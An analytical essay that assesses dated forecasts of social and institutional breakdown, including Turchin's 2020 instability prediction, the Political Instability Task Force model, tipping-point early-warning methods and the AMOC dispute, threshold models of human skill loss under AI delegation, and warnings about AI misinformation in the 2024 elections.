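Most of these forecasts concern what machines will be able to do. They usually cover the effects on society in a sentence or two, with no separate date. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would transform society, without saying how. Solomonoff compared it to relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, but he also hoped that intelligent machines would explain the new technologies and predict the results of social policies. Vinge thought human extinction was possible but, like Good and Solomonoff, didn't name any institution that would stop working.

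Kurzweil could win his bet in 2029 even if every court and central bank were still working as usual. Even fully automated AI research might change less than people expect. Wiblin thinks a shortage of computing power could limit the gain to a doubling of the pace, although a twentyfold gain is also possible.

Vinge's claim about competition comes closest to a testable statement about institutions, because it implies that governments can't stop the technology. A binding international halt that held until 2030 would count heavily against it. No such halt exists, though Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they want the world to be able to coordinate a pause.

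Vinge also expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, with productive work left to a shrinking elite. He did not say how much unemployment would count or when it should appear. Employers explicitly blamed AI for about 5% of the layoffs announced in 2025, which is as consistent with an ordinary round of automation as with his prediction.

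## Peter Turchin's 2010 forecast of unrest around 2020

In February 2010 *Nature* printed a short letter from Peter Turchin, who studied population dynamics at the University of Connecticut. Turchin wrote that the coming decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in western Europe and the United States, and that the pressures behind it "look set to peak in the years around 2020". Journalists returned to the letter in 2020, after dozens of American cities had imposed curfews during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The forecast, which did not involve AI, is now probably the best-known dated forecast of political instability.

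*Nature* had asked a number of scientists what they expected of the next ten years. Turchin (2020) recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that he already had a model of the United States whose results scared him, though he published the details only later. The central sentence of his forecast gave no measure of instability and no probability beyond "likely". It did make two claims about timing that can be checked: that instability would grow between 2010 and 2020, and that the pressures would peak near the end of that period.

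### How the theory works

Turchin's model belongs to structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed in a 1991 book on revolutions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarises the version for farming societies, in which population grows until land runs short, incomes fall to subsistence, and elites turn on one another.

Turchin's *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013) presents a modern version of the theory that starts with jobs instead of land. When more people want work than employers need, wages fall behind GDP per head. The money workers don't get goes to people at the top, so more people become rich or nearly rich. The number of top positions doesn't keep up (the US Senate still has 100 seats), and Turchin calls the resulting surplus of candidates "elite overproduction". Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites",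 who can organise everybody else's discontent. Meanwhile, the state borrows more and loses the public's trust.

Like Goldstone, Turchin compares revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly, and a forecaster can measure it. The trigger that releases it, such as the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit seller that set off the Arab Spring, is almost unpredictable. The theory can therefore identify a dangerous period but not the day unrest will start.

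### The political stress index

Turchin multiplies three factors to get the index, Ψ:

Ψ = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness

| Factor | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | (1/w) × U × A | w is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, U the share of people living in cities, A the share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite competition | e/ε | e is the elite's share of the population, ε the average elite income divided by GDP per head |
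| State weakness | (Y/G) × D | Y/G is public debt divided by GDP, D the share of people who distrust the government |

The elites divide whatever the workers don't receive, so ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force.

Suppose that half the population works and that w falls from 1 to 0.8. The elites' part of GDP rises from 50% to 60%. If there are also 20% more of them, their average income stays the same, but more people are competing for the same offices. With somewhat higher debt and distrust, the three factors change like this:

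| Factor | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | w = 1 | w = 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Elite competition | 1% of the population | 1.2% of the population | 1.20 |
| State weakness | debt 60% of GDP, distrust 60% | debt 70%, distrust 66% | 1.28 |
| Ψ | | | 1.93 |

No factor rises by more than 28%, yet the index almost doubles.

Growth in the elite has a disproportionate effect on the second factor because it also lowers ε. If the elite doubled in size while wages stayed the same, the second factor would quadruple. Turchin calculated the size of the elite from wages rather than counting it, using an equation in which the elite grows whenever wages are low. Falling wages therefore push up two of the three factors. The equation gave roughly a threefold increase in the elite after 1980, which Turchin checked against household wealth. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of American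 households worth over $1 million (in 1995 dollars) about doubled, and the share worth over $5 million more than quadrupled, which makes a threefold rise believable.

### Where the year 2020 came from

The index has no natural unit and no known level at which violence breaks out, so it can't be used alone to predict a year. In 2013 Turchin expected pressure to keep rising until about 2020 because the number of Americans in their twenties would peak in 2017 or 2018 and the Kondratiev cycle, a supposed long wave in the economy, would keep demand for labour weak.

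The date came more directly from a 50-year cycle. In *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, Turchin (2012) analysed 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events, and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Adding 50 years gives 2020. But three peaks contain only two intervals, and the peak expected around 1820 is missing. The blog Overcoming Bias found the pattern mildly persuasive. It noted that Turchin had found the cycle in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history, and that a longer cycle in his American data suggested a peak in the decades around 2040.

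Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, say that the forecast came from the pressure model alone, and that nobody should predict violence by counting the years since the last outbreak. Yet the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon after the letter, describes it as an argument about a predictable 50-year cycle. The cycle better explains why Turchin named 2020, though the pressures do give a reason to expect more unrest.

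### The retrospective in PLOS ONE

Turchin graded the forecast with Andrey Korotayev, who also fitted the hyperbola to Kurzweil's milestones. They used the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which counts political events by country and year, and chose two of its eight kinds of domestic conflict, anti-government demonstrations and riots. The archive defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government or its policies, and a riot as a violent demonstration or clash of more than 100 people.

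After 2010, both counts rose about tenfold in the United States and Britain, and France, Italy and Spain followed a similar path. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before then, depending on the country, so a forecast that extended the trend would have predicted a quiet decade. The data end in 2018, and Turchin and Korotayev finished the analysis in January 2020, so neither the pandemic nor the George Floyd protests affected the result.

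Turchin's forecast was a success. He published it in advance and correctly predicted that unrest would rise, even though the recent trend was downward.

Turchin's forecast was still easier to make than the comparison with a falling trend suggests. When a count is close to its lowest level in decades, a forecaster can predict a rise by expecting a return to the average. Turchin and Korotayev write that peaceful spells commonly last 25 to 50 years. They also recall 2010 as an optimistic time, citing Steven Pinker's argument that violence was in decline. But the Lexington Institute's commentator thought pessimism was "the order of the day", given a federal deficit of over 10% of GDP and a political system that seemed paralysed.

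Turchin and Korotayev also chose the measures after the decade was nearly over. They left out government crises, purges and revolutions because these are too rare in Western democracies for reliable statistics. Their selection probably doesn't explain the result, since Turchin (2020) reports that almost all the indicators they examined went up. A bigger weakness is that the archive counts events rather than the number of people who took part. One reader of Turchin's blog noticed that the enormous 2003 demonstrations against the Iraq war hardly show on the chart.

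### How far the result supports the theory

A correct forecast doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was correct. Between 1980 and 2010 the American stress index rose while riots stayed rare. The large spike in riots came in the late 1960s, when the index was low. Goldstone and Turchin, in *Welcome To The 'Turbulent Twenties'*, call the 1960s a high point for their indicators of resilience. Turchin can attribute that spike to the 50-year cycle, and the quiet decades to pressure that was building without a trigger. But if pressure can build for thirty years before anything happens, a rising index is little help in predicting which decade will be violent.

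The forecast also covered western Europe, but in 2010 Turchin had a full model only of the United States. Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues published one for Britain in 2017, in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*. France, Italy and Spain still had none in 2020. Unrest began rising in all five countries at about the same time, which could reflect similar pressures in each or a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis.

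Evidence from Poland is mixed. In *Political Stress Index of Poland*, Stachowiak and Pasek (2024) found that the simulated index matched the fall of communism very closely. Recent data let them measure the elite factor directly, and neither version of the model showed much pressure in Poland today.

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk rejects the theory, arguing that Turchin keeps changing who belongs to the elite, from people with high incomes to people in rare positions of influence. If "elite" means graduates, they are doing well, since only about 5% of recent American graduates are unemployed. If it means novelists and professors, there have always been too many applicants for those jobs. Mounk adds that the recent upheaval in American politics came mostly from working-class voters, and that counts of riots are a poor measure of instability.

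The complaint about definitions is fair, because a forecaster who can redefine the elite can find an oversized one in any period. But Mounk goes too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable, since Turchin has published a numerical test.

The forecast also looks better than it should because *Nature* collected several predictions and people remember the one that came true. If twenty forecasters each had a 20% chance of being right by luck, about four would seem to have foreseen events. Richard Cincotta, who worked on a demographic forecast for the same decade at the US National Intelligence Council, is much less famous than Turchin. Cincotta (2021) judged that the demographic forecast had done surprisingly well overall but had expected too much political liberalisation, in years when democracy was mostly declining.

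### The pandemic and the events of 2020

Turchin and Korotayev say that nobody using the theory predicted Covid-19. In their account, the pandemic added to existing pressures by hurting poorer Americans and reducing trust in government, and Floyd's death triggered the unrest. Police had killed about 400 Americans in the first five months of 2020, so Turchin asks why this death in particular led to protests.

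Goldstone and Turchin argue that the United States had come through earlier epidemics and racial protests with useful reforms, and that polarisation and decades of weak wages made 2020 different. That is plausible, but lockdowns and sudden unemployment might have caused unrest in a contented country too. The increase in unrest up to 2018 suggests that 2020 would have been fairly turbulent even without the virus, but it doesn't show how much smaller the protests would have been.

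Turchin and Korotayev's remark that epidemics are more common in periods of crisis gives their forecast less support, because Covid-19 began in China and an index of American wages and debt could hardly have been used to predict it. A better test would compare how much unrest the pandemic brought to countries with high and low stress scores, but in 2020 only two Western countries had full models.

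### Unrest and breakdown

Unrest can increase without institutions breaking down. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations, which a working democracy allows, were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev set aside the categories of unrest closest to breakdown as too rare to analyse.

Shortly before the 2020 election, Goldstone and Turchin made a more specific forecast that almost any result would bring protests on a scale not yet seen this century, and that Donald Trump, if he lost, would probably call the election rigged. Trump lost and did so, and a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. But the protests after the vote were smaller than those of the summer, and the electoral system, though severely strained, still worked. Congress confirmed the result by the morning of 7 January, and Joe Biden took office on schedule.

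The 2010 letter forecast instability, not collapse, so none of this counts against it. For the same reason, its success is poor evidence that anyone can predict when a court system or a state will fail.

### How wide "around 2020" became

Turchin's wording changed over the years:

| Written in | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Growing instability over the next decade, with pressures peaking around 2020 |
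| 2012 | A peak in about 2020, probably at least as high as the one around 1970 |
| 2016 | A peak in the 2020s |
| 2017 | Deadly violence above two stated thresholds by 2025 |
| 2020 | Growing instability over the whole of 2010–2020, with no particular year in mind |

RealClearHistory's *Can Scientific Methods Illuminate the Past?* gives the 2012 version, and Turchin's *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* gives the 2016 one. In June 2020, Turchin told TIME that such crises typically last five to 15 years. Together, these statements would fit serious unrest at almost any time from 2010 to the mid-2030s.

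The 2017 version is much the best for scoring. When critics asked for numbers, Turchin gave them in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He expected more than 100 events in five years, counting only those in which somebody died, and more than five deaths per million people over the same period. He added: "If violence doesn't exceed these thresholds by 2025, then SDT is wrong." (SDT is structural-demographic theory.)

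Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, declares the forecast fulfilled because the latest five-year period "just exceeded 100 events". He doesn't mention the second threshold of five deaths per million people, which is 1,700 deaths in a country of about 340 million. With little more than 100 events, that would mean around 17 deaths per event, which is hard to believe when most of the attackers acted alone. Deaths therefore very probably fell short of the threshold, and the theory failed on a plain reading of Turchin's own rule.

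Turchin had warned in 2017 that the death rate was an unstable measure, since one large bombing can dominate it, and that modern medicine now saves many people who would once have died of gunshot wounds. Both points are reasonable, but he already knew them when he set the threshold, and he did not change it.

The first threshold was also fairly easy to meet. In a comment on the original post, Mike Alexander estimated that mass shootings and similar rampages were already occurring about 70 times every five years. Because the margin is this small and Turchin's team maintains the database used to judge the result, an independent count would be useful.

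Turchin says that the dominance of lone attackers is new to him. It fits poorly with a theory about elites who mobilise crowds. If deadly events passed 100 only in the latest period, that kind of violence had not peaked around 2020. Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* (2026) puts today's violence far below that of America's worst eras, but says its trends resemble the beginnings of those eras.

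So the claim that instability would grow came true in the 2010s. The claim about a peak looks doubtful.

### Turchin's replies and later forecasts

When VICE asked Turchin whether he felt vindicated, he said that events had validated the theory "rather than me", and that nobody could have been certain. He distinguishes a scientific prediction, which tests a theory, from a prophecy. In 2017 he joked that his forecast might no longer hold if readers saw him testifying before Congress, because reforms could prevent the violence.

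In *Peter Turchin — Why Societies Fall Apart*, Walker presented Turchin with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history is unpredictable because new knowledge changes it, and anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. Turchin answered that accuracy has limits even in physics, where nobody can forecast the weather two weeks ahead. His answer defends forecasts of rising pressure better than forecasts of a specific year.

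Some of his newer forecasts are easier to check than others. In 2024, according to Fortune, he thought Western countries were in much more danger than Russia of a major outbreak of violence, but the report gives no deadline. His team is now building models of twelve countries and plans to publish predictions for the coming decades. If the team states its measures and thresholds in advance, these predictions will test his theory far better than the well-known success of his 2010 forecast alone.

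Turchin has also applied the theory to generative AI, which his 2010 model did not anticipate. In an essay on AI and the elites, he argues that earlier machines mostly hurt workers with little power to resist, whereas AI threatens graduates, who know how to organise. He worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, when their starting salaries had split into a group near $190,000 and a larger one near $60,000. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expects "a huge destabilizing shock" over perhaps a decade.

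In his index, unemployed professionals would increase elite competition, and lower pay would add to popular distress. But the share of tasks a machine could do doesn't show how many lawyers will lose their jobs, or how many of those would turn to revolution instead of other work. Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, but so are many ordinary politicians. He also agreed with a reader that the number of young adults at the age most prone to unrest is now falling, which should lower the index. Unlike his 2017 forecast, the essay doesn't give a level of unemployment or violence that would show he was wrong.

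## Whether statistical models can say when a state will fail

Statistical models can identify countries where the state is much more likely than usual to fail, but they are poor at predicting the year. The best-known evidence comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, published in 2010 by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, presented the group's model, which was meant to forecast upheaval two years ahead. Jack Goldstone, the lead author, also developed the theory of revolutions that Turchin built on.

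Goldstone and colleagues listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode could begin with a civil war, a genocide or political mass killing, or an "adverse regime change". Civil wars had to meet much the same death toll as in Marshall and colleagues' codebook, and their start was dated to the first year with at least 100 deaths. Adverse regime changes, the category closest to institutional breakdown, include the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia in the early 1990s, and a fall of at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Peaceful changes, such as Czechoslovakia's negotiated split in 1993, didn't count.

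The researchers then compared 117 of these onsets with stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years before each onset. They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of an onset multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 |
| Conflict next door | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, against fewer | 22 |
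| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 |
| Discrimination by the state | Severe discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 |

"Factionalism" here means polarised competition between blocs that refuse to compromise. Once the model included these four variables, urbanisation and public debt, both in Turchin's stress index, added nothing significant.

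### Why most flagged countries stayed stable

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004, using only data that an analyst would have had at the time. Each year they flagged the fifth of countries with the highest estimated risk. Counting each country once for each year gives these results:

| | Onset two years later | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
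| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets (86%), which is impressive with four variables. But only about 7% of its flags were followed by an onset in the target year, and the rest were false alarms. The rate for countries it did not flag was 0.3%.

Because onsets are rare, even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Onsets occurred in only 1.9% of all country-years, so 1,000 country-years contain about 19 onsets and 981 quiet years. A model that classifies 80% of each group correctly will catch about 15 of the onsets and wrongly flag about 196 of the quiet years, so only 7% of its flags are followed by an onset. For half its flags to be right, the model would have to catch the same number of onsets while wrongly flagging only about 1.5% of quiet years, instead of 20%.

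Some false alarms correctly identify a country that fails later. If the model flags a country every year from 1996 and it fails in 2000, the earlier flags all count as false alarms. The top tenth of the risk ranking, roughly 125 country-years, contained 14 of the 21 onsets, a hazard rate of about 11% a year. At a constant 11%, about 45% of these countries would fail within five years and 70% within ten. Goldstone and colleagues separately estimated how long countries last after entering the top tenth, and found that almost half fail within five years and nearly 70% within ten.

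The record looks much like a constant hazard, meaning the risk is the same every year. A country that stayed in the top tenth would have a 50% chance of an onset within about six years, but the 90% range for the date would run from five months to 25 years.

The model's accuracy fell only from about 80% to 75% when the data came from four years before the onset instead of two. Regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so they are more useful for identifying which countries are at risk than for predicting the year of onset.

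Even the model's ranking of countries has become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which is a serious problem for applying the model to AI. Wealthy democracies are also hard to model because they have had very few onsets of instability to learn from.

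### Candidacy and trigger

In *Candidacy and Trigger*, Sestak (2026), an independent researcher, asked whether a collapse builds up visibly beforehand. The data cover 1960 to 2023 and include five structural indicators: inequality, capital's share of income, the health of the worst-off, openness to trade and the quality of government. Sestak added figures on debt, market prices and recent trends, then compared 29 collapses with 60 control periods from twelve stable countries.

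The list of collapses is broad. It includes the end of the Soviet Union and the Syrian uprising, but also South Korea's 1997 currency crisis, which the state survived. Czechoslovakia's split appears twice, once for each successor state, although Goldstone and colleagues had excluded it because it was peaceful.

Sestak reports the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen collapse a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

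| Collapses | Indicators | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 54 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 49 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 26, chosen after seeing the results | 0.98 |
| 29 | Chosen afresh each time, without the collapse under test | 0.91 |

The headline figure of 0.93 therefore comes from a model with three times as many indicators as collapses. With 54 indicators and 77 cases, a simple weighted score can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the cases are labelled at random. Sestak guards against this by leaving out each collapse in turn and scoring it with a model fitted to the rest. The test in the last row also removes the advantage of choosing indicators with hindsight. Sestak treats its result of 0.91 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.99) as the fair figure.

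Even 0.91 is probably too high. When Slovakia is left out, the Czech Republic stays in, so the model has already been trained on a very similar case. The 60 controls are twelve countries at five dates each, and the procedure appears to split them without keeping each country's dates together. Some indicators are missing mainly for countries that collapsed, and Sestak warns that the method of filling the gaps may reveal which countries those were.

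The comparison was also easy because Sestak chose controls for their stability, whereas Goldstone and colleagues matched each failing country with stable ones from its own region. Results vary a lot by type of collapse, from at least 0.99 for separations to 0.79 for coups and 0.63 for currency crises, the last of which is not far above guessing.

An AUC doesn't give the probability of collapse. A third of the cases in the training data were collapses, while Sestak puts the real rate at a few per cent at most over five to ten years. The model gave a typical country a score of 0.81 on data for 2019–2023, so Sestak tells readers to use only the ranking of countries.

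That ranking comes with a forecast that more collapses will happen among the top 20 than the bottom 20 between 2026 and 2036. The forecast would be hard to get wrong, since the top 20 includes the Central African Republic and Lebanon, and the bottom 20 includes Denmark and Norway. At least three entries in the bottom 20 can't have a coup because they are World Bank groupings, such as North America, and not countries. The unexpected entries are a better test. India ranks third on structural indicators, and the Netherlands moves from 194th of 202 to tenth of 34 when market data are added.

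### Looking for a slow approach to collapse

If a state weakens gradually before it fails, the weakening might be detectable beforehand. The state would be like a ball in a bowl that somebody keeps jostling. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back to the middle and wanders further from it. At the tipping point, the bowl is flat and the ball rolls away. Somebody who can't see the bowl can still track the ball. Variance measures how widely it wanders, and autocorrelation measures how closely each reading of its position resembles the one before. Both should rise as the tipping point approaches.

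Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, set out the mathematics for a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. The speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the distance left to the tipping point, and the variance is inversely proportional to that speed. If the distance shrinks steadily over a century, the signals develop like this:

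| Years left | Speed of recovery | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Three quarters of the century pass before the variance has even doubled.

Sestak looked for these signals in yearly inequality figures for the ten years before each collapse and didn't find them. Autocorrelation and variance were both lower in the countries that collapsed than in the stable ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. The pressures that should raise inequality hadn't built up more in the countries that collapsed, either. Equations meant to predict the next change in inequality did essentially no better than assuming the average change.

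Yet the countries that later collapsed already looked different ten years earlier, especially in the quality of their governments. Sestak concludes that structural conditions make a country a candidate for collapse, and that a shock from outside the model, such as the Asian financial contagion of 1997, determines when it happens. A country can therefore stay fragile for decades and collapse only when a large enough shock arrives. This would also explain the nearly constant hazard in the Task Force's top tenth. Turchin makes a similar distinction between pressure and trigger.

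The evidence that risk is visible early is stronger than the evidence that outside events determine the timing. Part of the early difference may exist because very stable countries were chosen as controls. The search for slowing down was also limited, because ten yearly readings are far too few to measure one country's autocorrelation well, with a standard error of roughly 0.3. Averaging over many countries helps, but a state could also weaken in ways that might not affect inequality at all, such as a split in the army.

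"Outside" can also mislead, because it means outside the model's variables, not outside the country. Sestak names Lebanon's 2019 banking collapse as a trigger, although it was domestic and is also one of the 29 collapses.

Government debt worsened most sharply about three years before a collapse, and the current account about two years before. Sestak attributes around 30% of the model's discriminating power to such late changes. A forecaster might therefore use them to narrow the date to a period of several years, though the same changes must also occur in many countries that don't collapse.

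### Why early warnings rarely give a date

Early-warning signals work best when a system approaches its tipping point slowly, random disturbances are small and the record is long. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) describes two ways a system can tip without passing the point where its stable state disappears: a random shock can push it over, or conditions can change too fast for it to keep up. A large enough shock will tip even a very stable system without warning. If Sestak is right about triggers, many states collapse this way. The method would also be poorly suited to rapid change caused by AI, because it assumes that conditions hardly change while the observer gathers data.

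Early warning methods need a lot of data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that the signals in a climate model gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review, reports that the methods typically need long, detailed series without gaps, and that many climate records fall short. Few records of how a court or a central bank performs would be more suitable.

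An analyst has to extend the trend to get a date. If the distance to the tipping point shrinks steadily, one divided by the square of the variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. Von Foerster's group got their date the same way.

Suppose the variance has doubled in 75 years. The line then reaches zero 25 years later. But if disturbances take about a year to fade, a 50-year record gives the variance with a standard error of about 20%, by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula. An error of that size in the latest reading changes the answer a great deal:

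| Measured rise in variance over 75 years | Years until the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 48 |
| 2 times | 25 |
| 2.4 times | 16 |

This calculation still takes for granted that the tipping point exists and that the approach to it is steady.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water at depth. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used the sea-surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average warming from it, whereas an earlier study had subtracted that average once.

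They calculated variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows and found that both had left their normal range by the window centred on about 1970. They then fitted the tipping-point equation to estimate a date. Their April 2023 preprint gives 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128, if emissions continue as usual.

That interval already spans 94 years, and it is valid only if the equation is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume a saddle-node bifurcation and a steady approach to it. They defend the first assumption with climate models in which the circulation follows the expected curve, and the second with the equation's close fit to the temperature record.

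Their own simulations show how short the useful warning period can be. When the system approaches its tipping point over 110 years and variance is measured in 50-year windows, a rise in variance becomes reliably detectable in a window centred about 47 years before the tipping point. That window ends 25 years later, which leaves about 22 years' notice. The signal is no longer useful in windows centred less than about 16 years before the tipping point, because a random disturbance is likely to tip the system first.

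Ben-Yami and co-authors (2024) argue that the uncertainties are too large to use historical data to predict when major parts of the Earth system will tip. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the usual statistical warning signals depended on which stretch of time they analysed. They propose monitoring the flow of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern boundary instead, and think the real circulation is heading for a tipping point.

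Researchers who disagree about the date can still agree about the danger. Ben-Yami also co-wrote *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025). Others are less sure of the danger. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that recent work has found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. It adds that none of the main climate models in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel no longer had high confidence in that finding.

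The objection to the date predicted for the Atlantic seems stronger than the defence of it, even though the Atlantic is a favourable case for prediction, with 150 years of monthly temperatures and well-studied physics. States are a less favourable case, because no one has an accepted equation for how a parliament behaves, and its members can read the warning and react.

### Models in which AI pushes people past a threshold

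Several recent papers apply the same mathematics to AI, modeling a threshold beyond which human skill or institutional capacity collapses. Such a model could in principle estimate Hartzog and Silbey's "half-life".

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how skill fades when people hand over their work:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

H is human skill, D is the share of work delegated to AI, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. The small constant ε lets people relearn from nothing. Learning depends on the skill people still have, so once H is near zero, it hardly recovers even if the AI is taken away. People delegate more as K, the AI's ability relative to a human expert's, rises above their own skill.

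In simulations, average skill stays above 80% of its maximum while K is below 0.80, then falls to 59% at 0.85 and 16% at 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85 and use exam and coding benchmarks to place GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at 0.86. With a lower estimate of its bar exam result, GPT-4 would score 0.83, below the threshold. Later AI models score 0.94 or more, so by this measure AI passed the threshold by 2024. Their simulation model predicts that a collapse should follow but gives no calendar date for it.

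Park and colleagues say current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Even the rates rest on only one measured decline in each of four fields. For example, after 12 weeks of using AI, endoscopists working without it found 21% fewer precancerous growths, which implies a loss of about 2% a week. Ordinary exponential decay, which has no threshold, fits that figure just as well. The researchers' equation also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they accept that this doesn't show technology caused the declines.

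Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, is concerned with the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People build this capacity by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults and testing alternatives, and they lose it when AI does the exploring for them. The collapse depends on an assumption of increasing returns, meaning that capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild once little is left. The table uses Battu's example and then repeats the calculation with constant returns:

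| Intensity of AI use | Lasting capacity, increasing returns | Lasting capacity, constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 71% | 80% |
| 0.58 | 54% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% |

The two versions are almost impossible to tell apart up to an intensity of 0.25. One then collapses between 0.58 and 0.60, while the other declines smoothly. Battu says the figures are illustrations, not calibrated estimates, and that AI which encouraged people to explore would have the opposite effect.

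Only Sahoo (2026) gives a number of years, in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In this scenario, their capacity to make decisions without AGI passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Each year, full delegation to AGI removes 8% of the remaining capacity and disuse removes another 9%.

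These rates come largely from studies of outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skill. Sahoo considers 3% to 15% for delegation and 2% to 15% for disuse. If both occur, capacity would halve in about 13 years at the low end and in less than two at the high end, so a margin of three years either side of the main estimate of 18 years looks far too narrow. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo reports checking the predictions against historical data on institutions, but those data include no government that had handed its decisions to AGI.

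Experiments could at least test whether a threshold exists. Park and colleagues suggest withdrawing AI to see whether skill returns as it would after ordinary forgetting. Battu suggests bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, then giving them unfamiliar problems. If their results depend only on their current level of use, the model of a slowly depleted capacity is unnecessary.

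## Warnings that AI would disrupt the elections of 2024

About two billion people voted in national elections in 2024, after many warnings that AI-generated falsehoods could sway the results or destroy trust in them. Researchers later found fewer fakes than people had feared, and no result that AI had clearly changed. Romania is harder to judge, because its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election that December and mentioned AI in its ruling.

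### "Could", "may" and "will"

The best-known warning is in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024. The warning covered the next two years and extended to civil conflict and "state collapse in more extreme cases". The World Economic Forum (2024) used firmer language in an article about the report. Insurance Business' *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns* includes a similar warning from Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, a partner in the report.

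A security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, issued an academic warning in May 2024. The Independent reported it before the UK's July election in *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says*.

| Warning | Words used | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, report | False information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" | Nothing, because of "may" |
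| World Economic Forum, article | False information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" | Two years without a serious challenge, if the Forum had defined one |
| Klint, in Insurance Business | "It could lead to elected governments' legitimacy being put into question" | Nothing, because of "could" |
| Turing Institute, as The Independent put it | Deepfakes "could be used to create fake political endorsements" | Nothing, because of "could" |

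A warning that something could happen is useful if the danger is likely enough to prepare for, but none of these warnings gave a probability. The Forum's report contains a percentage that could be mistaken for one. In autumn 2023, the Forum asked 1,490 experts to pick, from a list of 20 risks, up to five that were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Of these experts, 53% picked AI-generated misinformation, which came second to extreme weather at 66%. Some of those who picked it may still have thought a crisis unlikely.

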